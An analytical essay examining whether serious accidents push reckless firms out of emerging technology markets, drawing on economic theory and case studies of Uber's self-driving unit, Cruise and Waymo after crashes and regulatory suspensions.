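# Do serious accidents drive reckless firms out of emerging technology markets?

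## The claim and how it can be tested

Selection for safety occurs when careless firms leave a market more often than careful ones because of the harm they cause. Some economists and policy writers expect this to happen largely on its own. In their view, a firm that causes a catastrophe loses its customers, investors, insurance or permits and goes out of business, and the remaining firms are more careful on average. The idea is appealing for emerging technologies because the first products often go on sale before regulators have rules for them. It can be tested in self-driving cars, airlines, new kinds of aircraft, financial technology and AI.

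Testing the claim means finding out whether accidents reliably remove reckless firms, whether they do so soon enough to prevent further harm, and whether the firms would have closed anyway. These points are much harder to establish than examples of firms that closed after a terrible accident, which are easy to find.

### Why competition might remove careless firms

The most general argument for the claim applies even if nobody wants safety. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian 1950) explains business behavior without assuming that managers know how to maximize profit. It argues that firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever they intended. Alchian imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gas stations. An observer who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still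 carry traffic, even though no traveler planned the route. By the same reasoning, if carelessness costs a firm more than it saves, careless firms run out of money, even if no manager in the industry understands the risks.

Alchian cautioned that survival depends on being better than one's actual competitors, so an industry of uniformly careless firms would still have survivors. He added that the greater the uncertainty, the more likely profits are to go to the bold and lucky instead of the careful. He illustrated the role of luck with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long clean record may also be due to luck, and this possibility is hardest to dismiss where serious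 accidents are rare and the technology is new.

Alchian did not say how carelessness comes to cost money. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out one way, asking when the loss of future sales is enough to keep a firm honest about quality with no court to enforce its promises. In their model a firm that keeps its quality up earns a profit H in every period. A firm that secretly cuts quality earns a larger profit C once, and then every customer leaves. With an interest rate r, the firm keeps its promise if

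H / r > C / (1 + r)

At 5 percent interest, cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times H, the profit from an ordinary honest period. H counts only profit above the costs a firm could recover by leaving the market, so where competition has driven prices down to those costs, H is zero and cheating always pays. Klein and Leffler concluded that customers can discipline only a firm with something to lose, such as a good margin, a valuable brand or equipment it cannot resell. A start-up living on its investors' money has no current profit to lose, so only the profits it hopes to earn later can restrain it. If it expects to run out of cash first, it has little reason to hold back.

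The model also assumes that buyers know who made the product, that all of them hear of the cheating by the next period, that the firm cannot return to the industry under a new name, and that nobody knows in advance when it will stop trading. If everyone knows which period is the last, the firm will cheat in it and buyers will expect that. The firm then has nothing to gain from being honest in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

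There is good evidence that customers react to serious accidents. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argued that for many widely sold products, market forces and regulation already do so much for safety that customers' lawsuits may not be worth their cost. After seven people died in 1982 from contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, its market share fell from 35 percent to 5 percent. Sales of Odwalla's juices fell by 90 percent in 1996, when bacteria in them killed one person and made sixty others ill. Both brands stayed on the market, however, and Tylenol had won back a 24 percent share before the end of 1982.

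James Gattuso of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a blunter version of the claim about airlines in *Airline Safety Soars to New Heights* (2013), written shortly after an Asiana jet crash-landed in San Francisco and killed three passengers. "No one makes money by putting passengers in danger," he argued, and he named Air Florida and ValuJet as carriers that learned this from catastrophic accidents in 1982 and 1996. Fatal accidents involving US carriers had fallen from 46 in the 1970s to 30 in the 1990s and nine in the decade before he wrote, although the government gave up control of fares and routes in 1978. His figures are a fair answer to those who predicted that deregulation would make flying much deadlier. But they cannot show that competition removed the dangerous airlines, because, as Gattuso conceded, federal safety regulation stayed in place throughout and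 safety improved at about the same pace before and after deregulation.

### How an accident can end a firm

Exit means that a firm or business unit stops offering the product, whether through closure, bankruptcy, sale or a decision by its parent company. An accident rarely causes exit directly. Usually, someone must first learn something from the accident and then withdraw something the firm needs to stay in the market.

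Customers can punish a firm by spending less on its products, but they first have to learn that a product is dangerous and which firm made it. Polinsky and Shavell expect them to miss harms that are small, infrequent, concealed, hard to trace or slow to appear. Customers also have little reason to act when the victims are strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill or a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. Even airline passengers, whose own safety is at stake, struggle to judge an airline. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, pointed out that crashes are so rare, and seem so random across carriers, that they have little long-term effect on which airline people choose.

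Investors and parent companies can act with less knowledge of the engineering. They withdraw capital once they learn that the likely costs, including delay, exceed the profit they hoped for. A parent company can do this in one board meeting. It can also close a careful unit because money is short, which is one reason an exit alone is weak evidence that the firm was reckless.

Insurance can separate careful firms from reckless ones only if the insurer learns how risky each firm is, and can then raise its premium or refuse cover. Moses and Savage found that airline premiums usually followed the record of the whole industry, not that of the individual carrier. When premiums are set this way, careful airlines help pay for the accidents of careless ones.

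Courts need proof that the firm caused the harm and, under ordinary negligence law, that it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for harm it caused even if it was not negligent. Courts award money damages, often years later, and a judgment-proof firm, whose assets and insurance are smaller than the damages it could owe, does not pay them in full. The prospect of bankruptcy may also change a firm's behavior beforehand. Moses and Savage described models in which firms close to failure cut safety because their shareholders would not bear the cost of an accident. They also gave the counterargument that a struggling airline usually hopes for a buyer, and a crash lowers the price. They thought theory could not settle which effect is stronger.

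Before they can act, regulators must learn that a firm has broken a rule or cannot operate safely. Their main tool is permit suspension, which withdraws the firm's permission to operate or test for a time or until it meets certain conditions. Suspension protects bystanders as well as customers, and it can take effect overnight. But it depends on having enough inspectors, and a rush of new firms can overwhelm them. Moses and Savage cite a calculation that the Federal Aviation Administration had four inspectors per airline in 1978 and 1.5 in 1985. The agency admitted that its staff left most routine inspection undone while they certified new airlines.

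Staff are often the first to learn that managers ignore warnings. They can then quit, and sometimes take the evidence to a regulator or a newspaper. This could put a firm out of business if it depends on a few scarce engineers. It could also make things worse, if the people who worry most leave first and the firm carries on without them.

These channels reinforce one another. A suspended permit frightens investors, and a lawsuit can reveal documents that alarm an insurer. Identifying what drove a firm out therefore requires checking which party acted first.

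### Selection, deterrence and learning

An industry can become safer after an accident even if no firm leaves it, through deterrence or learning. Deterrence is the extra care firms take because they fear the consequences of an accident. Klein and Leffler's model is one of deterrence, because when the price is high enough, no firm cheats and so none loses its customers. Learning occurs when a surviving firm or its competitors change their practice after an accident. Alchian emphasized learning under the name of imitation, in which firms copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common.

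Writers who defend the market's record on safety tend to treat deterrence, selection and learning as one process, but the differences matter considerably for policy. Deterrence can work before anyone is hurt, whereas selection removes a firm only after it has caused harm. That may be tolerable for contaminated juice and intolerable for a technology whose first serious accident could be very large. Learning may even require keeping the firm that had the accident in the market, since it is sometimes the one that understands the accident best. Selection also weakens when there is a strong spillover, meaning harm or benefit to competitors from one firm's accident. If customers abandon the whole industry, the careful firms may close along with the careless one.

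It matters just as much whether the market or the law drove the firm out. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared the stock market losses of firms that broke environmental law with the fines, damages and clean-up costs they faced. The losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, leaving little sign of a separate reputational penalty. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the work with newer data. They found smaller negative abnormal returns (share price falls that general market movements do not explain) and still no significant reputational penalty on average. Most victims of pollution buy nothing from the polluter, which makes pollution hard for the market to punish, so the result may not apply to airlines or cars. But it does show that a loss that looks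 like punishment by the market can be investors' estimate of the legal penalties.

The same confusion can arise with exits. Suppose a regulator suspends a firm's permit after an accident, the firm's revenue stops, and its investors then give up. The firm's exit followed an accident, but it does not support the claim that markets make technologies safe without regulators unless there is reason to think the investors would have left anyway.

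### Why the accident cannot be the proof of recklessness

A firm counts as reckless here only if evidence other than the accident itself shows that it took risks a careful competitor would have avoided. Otherwise the claim is circular, because a firm's accident and closure would be used to prove that it was reckless, and then to prove that accidents remove reckless firms. Alchian recognized this problem in 1950, writing that firms that depart from the usual rules "become" innovators if they succeed and "become" reckless if they fail.

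People are strongly tempted to reason this way even when they are trying to be fair. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave 76 Stanford students a half-hour presentation about a city with a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ a winter operator to raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 percent. Some students had to decide before any flood had happened, and 24 percent would have hired the operator. The others heard almost the same evidence as a trial after a flood, and 57 percent held the city liable for not hiring one. In half of the trials, the judge told the students to think about how events might have turned out differently, but this made no measurable difference.

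The sample was small and the students did not deliberate as a jury would, but the gap is wide. The people who usually call a firm reckless (investigators, journalists, plaintiffs' lawyers) all begin their work knowing that the accident happened. The best evidence is therefore a record made before the accident, such as an engineer's warning or an inspector's citation. An investigator's later findings are still useful if they identify something specific, like a safety system that the firm switched off and its competitors kept on. A finding that the firm "should have known" is much weaker evidence.

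### What to count, and what to ask of each exit

Firms can meet one of four outcomes, and the claim is about all of them.

| | The firm exits | The firm survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious accident** | Supports the claim if the firm was reckless and the accident caused the exit | Counts against the claim if the firm was reckless |
| **No serious accident** | Shows how often firms close for other reasons | Mixes careful firms with reckless ones that have been lucky |

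Most arguments for the claim draw only on the top left cell. Testing it also requires the closure rate among accident-free firms, because many firms in new industries close for lack of money or demand. If four out of ten firms that had a serious accident closed, and forty out of a hundred accident-free firms closed over the same years, the accidents made no visible difference. Alchian made the same point about firms that last a century, arguing that we can infer nothing from them until we know how many firms started. The bottom right cell is the hardest to fill in, because almost nobody investigates a company to which nothing has happened.

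When a firm exits after an accident, a test should compare the time it took to exit with the time in which it could do further harm. A slow exit leaves more time for a second accident to hurt people. Delay also matters for incentives, because in Klein and Leffler's model a firm gains more by cheating the longer buyers take to return and react.

Whether accidents drive out the right firms is a separate question, since reckless firms may stay while careful ones leave. Audi's US sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to under 23,000 in 1988 after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. A US study later attributed the problem to drivers. Polinsky and Shavell use the episode to show how strongly beliefs about safety affect demand, but it also shows that buyers abandoned a manufacturer over a fault that may never have existed.

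The last test is whether a firm's people, technology and practices leave the market with it or only change owner. A sale can move the same software and engineers to a new company within weeks. That may be an improvement if the buyer is more careful, but it does not remove them from the market. Sometimes not even the owner changes. Some US trucking and bus companies with a history of safety violations, which officials call chameleon carriers, close and register again under a new identity. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 1,136 new applicants with signs of being chameleon carriers in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. Of the applicants with those signs, 18 percent were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6 percent of other new applicants. The government's vetting program for new applicants did not cover freight carriers, which made up 98 percent of new applicants.

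## Uber and Cruise after their cars hit pedestrians

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, dragged a woman about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Uber no longer builds self-driving cars, and Cruise no longer exists. A simple count would include both as firms driven out by accidents, even though Uber kept its program for almost three years after the death, GM funded Cruise for another fourteen months, and Uber and GM both had other good reasons to stop.

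### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Uber, the ride-hailing company, set up its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in 2015 to develop self-driving cars. By early 2018 the unit had more than 1,000 employees. In Tempe alone it had 40 modified Volvo SUVs and 254 operators, who sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the collision there between one of these SUVs and a pedestrian. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account of the crash.

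On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. A car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) was approaching at 44 mph under software control. Its radar detected her from about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. ATG had limited the software's braking to roughly three-quarters of the maximum possible on that road, but the car could still have stopped in about 90 feet.

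Uber's software never correctly identified the pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two before classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. ATG had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators regularly encountered jaywalkers and its trainers prepared them to do so.

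The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 75 feet from Herzberg and too close to stop within ATG's braking limit. ATG's engineers had built in a one-second pause before any emergency braking because they worried about false alarms. The operator was supposed to act during the pause, but nothing alerted her that it had begun. When it ended, the software still did not brake hard, because ATG had set it to do so only to prevent a crash, not to make one less severe. It sounded a warning with 0.2 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

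The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It said the contributing causes included ATG's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

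### What Uber knew beforehand

The evidence that Uber was reckless is unusually good, and much of it dates from before the crash. Five days earlier, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck program, had emailed executives including the head of ATG, Uber's self-driving unit. According to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, he warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents," that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that managers left incident logs unread for days or weeks. He wanted Uber to cut the fleet by up to 85 percent and to stop testing after every accident. Gizmodo's *The Deadly Recklessness of the Self-Driving Car Industry* reported that he also asked for a second safety driver in each car.

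Miller was working for a self-driving truck start-up by the time the email leaked, but he wrote it before anyone had died, so hindsight could not have influenced it. ATG's own records look milder, listing 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, including 33 in which another vehicle hit Uber's. The two counts may not be comparable, since Miller complained about the operators as well as the software and may have included damage done while people were driving.

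Uber had stopped using a second safety driver in the fall of 2017. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that some employees had objected. Waymo, Google's self-driving company, also used lone operators, one of whom fell asleep at the wheel, according to Gizmodo. But Uber's software needed human intervention far more often. In California in 2017, Waymo's cars drove more than 5,500 miles per intervention and those of GM, whose program was Cruise, drove 1,200, according to Business Insider. The *New York Times* reported that Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles in Arizona. Differences in road difficulty and in how companies count interventions are unlikely to explain a gap of about four hundred to one between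 Waymo and Uber.

ATG also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, ATG moved its radars to a different frequency, agreed with Volvo which commands should take priority, and left the factory braking on. These changes took nine months at most, so Uber could have made them before putting the cars on public roads.

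Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use, even though it rarely checked the video from inside the cars. It retrained nine and fired nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever looked at Vasquez's recordings. ATG had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

An earlier episode in California shows a weakness in permit suspension, which is that a company can move its tests to another state. In December 2016, people in San Francisco saw Uber's cars running red lights. Uber blamed its human drivers, but according to Morris, it emerged two months later that the software had been at fault. California officials stopped the tests within days because Uber had no permit. Uber then moved the cars to Arizona, which did not require developers to apply for one, and Herzberg later died there.

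### From the suspension to the sale

Uber stopped testing in every city on March 19, before any regulator had acted. A week later, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended its permission to test there. Fortune (2018) reported that he told Uber's chief executive the crash was "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. Uber's cars were already off the road, but the suspension prevented the company from resuming tests in Arizona. In May, ATG closed its Tempe operation and laid off Vasquez.

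The legal consequences for Uber were slight. It reportedly settled a claim by Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*). In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that she saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The state prosecuted only Vasquez, the employee Uber had failed to supervise. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

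ATG learned from the crash while it was still in the market. By the time it went back on the road in Pittsburgh on December 20, 2018, nine months after the crash, it had put two people in each car again, with a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away. It had also created a safety department under an experienced outsider, removed the one-second pause and taught the software to expect jaywalkers. When ATG reran the Tempe crash in simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

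But the new caution slowed ATG down. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, ATG was still testing only on a one-mile loop near its headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority" at the time of the crash, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

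Herzberg's death and Miller's email do not seem to have deterred investors. In April 2019, thirteen months after the death, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and the Japanese investment group SoftBank paid $1 billion for about 14 percent of ATG, valuing it at $7.25 billion. They knew about both the death and the email, and were as well placed as anyone to punish Uber by withholding money.

On December 7, 2020, Uber announced that Aurora, a self-driving start-up half ATG's size, would acquire the unit. Under the terms in Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), filed with the US securities regulator that day, Uber would also invest $400 million in Aurora. Uber expected to own about 26 percent of the combined company. The deal closed in January 2021.

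### Why Uber gave the unit up

Uber paid $400 million to complete the sale of its self-driving unit, ATG, to Aurora, which suggests it had lost patience with the unit. ATG was spending about $500 million a year and would have run out of money by the end of 2021, according to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020). Some of Uber's investors had been pressing its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, for months to reconsider, including SoftBank, which had put money into the unit only a year and a half earlier.

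Uber could not afford to wait for its self-driving unit to become profitable. It reported net losses of $8.5 billion for 2019 and $6.8 billion for 2020. In the last quarter of 2020, with much of the world under lockdown, the value of the rides it sold was about half that of a year earlier. On Uber's *Q4 2020 Earnings Call* (2021), Khosrowshahi presented the sale of the unit as one of 17 transactions that year meant to focus the company on rides and deliveries.

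The best evidence that Uber sold ATG for financial reasons is the other businesses it gave up. These were Jump, its bicycle and scooter business, and Elevate, its air taxi unit, which went to the aircraft developer Joby in the same month that Aurora took over ATG. Elevate had no accident like the one that killed Herzberg, but like ATG it was costly and would not earn anything for years. Business Insider noted that Khosrowshahi had also thought about closing the self-driving program when he joined Uber in August 2017, seven months before the crash.

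Uber's spending also suggests that the crash did not lead it to shrink its self-driving unit, ATG. Uber reported that the segment containing ATG lost $105 million in the last quarter of 2018 and $130 million in the last quarter of 2019. The losses fell to $72 million at the end of 2020, after the pandemic had begun.

The accident could have driven Uber out only by delaying its program. Uber had hoped to open a driverless taxi service in Arizona by December 2018. Instead it spent those months off the road, and the next year on a one-mile loop, while Waymo logged millions of miles. The sale to Aurora valued ATG at about $4 billion, according to Reuters figures in Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020), or a little over half of investors' 2019 valuation. ATG might have had more to show if it had kept testing. But its cars were struggling to go 13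 miles without human help, so Uber was not going to open a taxi service within nine months even without the crash. Chapman and Hull list the death as one of several troubles, along with a damaging trade-secrets lawsuit by Waymo and the industry's realization that self-driving would take much longer than expected. The accident probably weakened ATG and lowered its price, but Uber would most likely have sold it anyway.

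Customers played almost no part in this. ATG had stopped carrying passengers in November 2017, so it had no riders to lose, and Herzberg had never been a customer.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise was much further along than Uber had been, and by the summer of 2023 it was selling driverless rides in San Francisco. On the night of October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled.

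Cruise said its car could not have avoided hitting the woman. But the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, when she had gone under the front of the car. Pulling out of traffic makes sense after a minor side collision, so the car kept driving and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise was responsible for the dragging, although the Nissan's driver was to blame for the first impact.

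Over the following day Cruise employees met officials from several agencies and played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging. The connection was poor, and the picture froze and went black. Gizmodo reported that Cruise's staff said nothing and hoped the video would show the officials what had happened. According to the engineer Dan Luu's notes on the case, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, maintained that it had seen only part of the accident and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Federal car-safety regulators and the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, made similar complaints.

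Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators (ITS International, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*), but it harshly criticized the company's leaders. It found that they gave the press and public selective information because they were "fixated" on correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident (IoT World Today). It also criticized an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators (Fortune, 2024).

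Cruise paid for this investigation, and the lenient part of its findings is hard to accept given what the company later admitted. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, left out the dragging. A bad internet connection may explain why an official missed part of a video, but it doesn't explain why Cruise left the dragging out of a written report.

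The evidence of recklessness before the collision is weaker for Cruise than for Uber. In August 2023 the DMV had told Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire truck. The Intercept later reported on internal documents that described trouble recognizing children and large holes in the road. These were real warnings, but none concerned the maneuver that injured the woman, and nobody has produced a Cruise equivalent of Miller's email. Cruise's proven misconduct was dishonesty with regulators after the accident, which is a different failing from recklessness, even if the two often go together.

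### The suspension and the closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the collision. Two days later Cruise parked its driverless cars across the country, including in states where no regulator had ordered it to. Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned on November 19. In December the company dismissed nine senior managers and laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff.

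The penalties Cruise agreed to over the next year were small, totaling about $2.1 million. Cruise made the Public Utilities Commission a settlement offer on January 5, 2024, and eventually agreed to pay $112,500. In September it paid NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports. It accepted a $500,000 fine in the criminal settlement of November 14, and in return prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it met their conditions for three years.

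GM kept backing Cruise at first, putting in another $850 million in June 2024 and hiring a new chief executive. Cruise sent its cars back out with safety drivers in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston. In August it made a deal with Uber that would have put its cars on Uber's app in 2025.

On December 10, 2024, less than a month after the criminal settlement, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxis. It cited the time and money needed to expand the business and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market," and did not mention the collision. GM planned to move Cruise's engineers into its own teams and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

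### Concealment, the crash or the money

Cruise's downfall is often blamed on the cover-up, and a good deal of evidence supports this view. A human driver had caused the first impact, and the woman survived. The DMV let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the collision. Most of the managers who lost their jobs in December 2023 had worked on law, policy or operations, and both federal penalties were for what Cruise had reported, not for how its car had driven. If Cruise had called the DMV the next morning and described the dragging, it might well have kept its permits, perhaps with a smaller fleet and a software recall.

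One problem with this reading is that the DMV's suspension order cited misrepresentation but also found that Cruise's cars were not safe for the public to use. Once officials knew that a Cruise car could drive off with a person underneath it, they had grounds to act regardless of how the company had behaved. They may have waited three weeks only because they didn't know sooner.

GM's timing is a bigger problem for the claim that concealment finished Cruise. GM kept funding Cruise for another year after the winter of 2023, when the company had no California permit, no chief executive and several open investigations. That winter would have been the natural time to close it if concealment had been the cause, but GM withdrew after the regulators had settled and most of the legal uncertainty had gone. The fines cannot have driven the decision either, since all three together came to less than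 one day of the spending GM expected to save.

Cruise's losses were much larger: by GM's accounts, about $1.9 billion in 2022, the year before the collision, and about $2.7 billion in 2023. *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024) reports that more than $10 billion had gone into Cruise since 2016, and *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (Krisher, 2024) describes it as a money-losing unit. GM's main business is selling cars, and running a taxi fleet would have needed billions of dollars more before it made a profit.

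Still, GM's explanation deserves some suspicion. The company had just settled a criminal case involving its subsidiary, so it had every reason to talk about capital and competition instead. The market had also become "increasingly competitive" partly because Cruise had spent a year out of it. Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco while Cruise had no driverless cars on the road anywhere. Besides losing Cruise a year of fares, the suspension left the market to its strongest rival and made it much more expensive for GM to catch up.

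The concealment most likely led to the departure of Cruise's managers and made the suspension longer and harsher than the crash alone would have. The suspension then probably made it more expensive for GM to stay in a business on which it was already losing about $2 billion a year, and GM decided to leave. If Cruise had been honest and the suspension short, GM would probably have kept it going into 2025. It is unclear whether Cruise would have lasted much longer, because its losses had been growing before the collision.

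If this is right, Cruise offers only limited support for the claim that markets remove careless firms. The DMV acted first, and GM stopped funding Cruise more than a year later. Together they removed a firm that regulators had caught misleading them. A more careless rival might have been treated more leniently if it had reported its accidents promptly, or might have faced no response at all if it had hidden them better.

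### Where the people and the software went

Very little of either program left the industry. About 1,200 employees of Uber's unit moved to Aurora, which had 600 of its own. *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era* (Crowe, 2020) reported that Eric Meyhofer, who had run ATG and received Miller's warning, did not go with them. Some of those who moved had already worked with Aurora's chief technology officer, Drew Bagnell, who was at ATG before he left to help start Aurora.

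Aurora put the combined team to work on trucks first, and in spring 2025 it began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without drivers. Raquel Urtasun, ATG's chief scientist, left to found Waabi, another driverless truck company, and Uber invested in it.

Some of the lessons from the Tempe crash moved to Aurora with ATG's staff. Nat Beuse, a former federal car-safety official who had joined ATG after the crash, became Aurora's head of safety. That is a gain, and it would have been harder to achieve if Uber had shut the unit and dispersed its engineers. The sale also interrupted ATG's safety work. In May 2019, ATG had told the NTSB that it would need four or five years to put in place a full safety management system, a formal company-wide method of finding and controlling risks, but Uber agreed to sell the unit 19 months later.

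Cruise's staff fared worse than Uber's. GM bought out the other shareholders and in February 2025 laid off about half of the remaining staff, roughly 1,000 people. It moved most of the rest to driver assistance for its own cars. Later that year it announced that it would use Cruise's technology in a system, due in 2028, that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. By then Sterling Anderson was in charge of GM's products. He had co-founded Aurora, the company that took over Uber's self-driving unit. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's former chief executive, started a company that makes household robots.

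Uber returned to robotaxis through partnerships, leaving other companies to build the cars and take responsibility for the driving software. It began offering rides in Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix in October 2023, the same month that Cruise lost its permits, and added Austin and Atlanta in 2025. In July 2025 it agreed to a plan for at least 20,000 robotaxis made by the carmaker Lucid, with driving software from the start-up Nuro.

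## Self-driving firms that survived accidents, and firms that closed without one

Uber and Cruise left the market after their cars hit pedestrians. Other self-driving companies had accidents and stayed, and many others closed without having a serious accident.

### Waymo's freeway suspensions

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, provides more than 95 percent of robotaxi rides in the United States. It began selling freeway trips in California in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. According to Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), one passenger wrote that his car "blasted through cones," swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and in June recalled its software, though a US recall can consist of a software update. It gradually returned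 to the freeways from late July, as Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

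On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day. The ban will last until the company shows that it has corrected the fault, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a correction and keeping all 4,488 cars off freeways.

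The California DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, but it only added a freeway restriction to Waymo's and left the firm in business, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, and it continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The DMV also acted before any of the closed-lane incidents had caused a collision or injury, which is earlier than customers and courts usually act.

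It is harder to say whether Waymo was reckless. It had known about the problem since May and kept selling freeway rides through the October incidents until the regulator stepped in. But it had paused the service voluntarily in May, and no other robotaxi company publishes enough about its freeway driving to show whether a careful competitor would have stopped sooner.

### How much Waymo's safety record covers

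Waymo has the best-documented safety record in the industry. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 82 percent fewer. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death. The human figures come from police records, which Waymo weights toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes.

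The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, independently reached similar results in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes that injured someone. The study counted only crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police.

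One objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are in the car to be injured in a crash. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag inflates have also fallen by 82 percent, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. This is a good answer, but it doesn't cover pedestrians.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so miles driven years ago may be of little use in judging the cars on the road today. Waymo does pool data from different software versions, because splitting the data would leave too few miles for each. But over 100 million of its miles, more than a third of the total, date from the first half of 2026. The reduction in injury crashes was 82 percent both before and after Waymo added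 those miles. If the newer software had been much worse, the reduction would have shrunk. Reimer's doubt is stronger for the software Waymo has used since July, which the data do not yet include.

The bigger gap is freeways, which are missing from both the human figures and the miles that IIHS studied. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that interstates and freeways account for 22 percent of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. Crash statistics also leave out cases where a car drives into a closed lane without hitting anything. Waymo has also driven too few miles to judge its death rate. American drivers have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate Waymo would have had only about three deaths in all its miles.

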